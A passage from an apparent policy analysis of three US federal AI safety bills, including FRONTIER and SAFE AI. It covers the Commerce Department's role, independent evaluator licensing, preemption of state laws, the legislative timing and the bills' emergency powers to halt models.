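All three bills rely on the Commerce Department, which was responsible for the Section 232 inquiries, the chip controls and the June order against Anthropic. According to Fidler and Kristoffersen, FRONTIER's supporters chose Commerce so that AI governance would not end up "buried inside the national security apparatus". That should reduce secrecy, but it puts safety in a department that exists to promote business. Using outside evaluators, as Leicht prefers, would partly address this problem. FRONTIER would let the regulator license evaluators only if they were independent of the AI industry, but they would still depend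 on the regulator for their licences.

FRONTIER grew out of a draft whose override of state laws on building AI models would have expired after three years unless Congress renewed it (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). This expiry date protected the states' powers but did not limit the federal regulator's. The three bills now leave stronger state laws in place, so a state could keep its own safety rules if the federal ones changed purpose.

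Any bill that does not pass before the new Congress meets in January will have to start again. Democrats will then control both chambers, but President Trump can veto what they pass, and in September he called the idea that AI will destroy the world a "hoax". Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) expects interest from both parties but considers the scope and timing of any law uncertain. Leicht would accept an imperfect bill soon because he fears that a law written after a disaster would give more power to the executive, as the PATRIOT Act did.

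Under the SAFE AI bill, the commerce secretary's emergency powers to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of the bill's other measures would take 18 months to start. For much of that time, the secretary could halt a model before the standards for judging it were in force.
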